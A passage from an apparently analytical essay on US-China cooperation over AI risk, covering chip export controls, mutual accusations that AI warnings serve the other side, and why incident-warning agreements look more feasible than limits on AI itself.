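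So far, no government has given anything up. The US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said afterwards that keeping America's technological lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Each side has also treated warnings about AI as a trick to help the other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that Trump called existential fears a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state-backed media accused Amodei of fearmongering to help the United States. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings event that arms control is not a suitable framework at this stage because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data.

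The hopeful examples are also selectively chosen. The Geneva talks of 2024 could have been a foundation for cooperation too, but they led to nothing for two years.

The optimists have the better case on incident warnings, because an agreement on warnings can require little of its parties and still work, as the US-Soviet hotline did. The sceptics are more convincing about limits on AI itself, because earlier limits depended on technology that talks did not produce. Cheap substitutes made it possible to give up CFCs, and satellites let the superpowers count each other's missiles.
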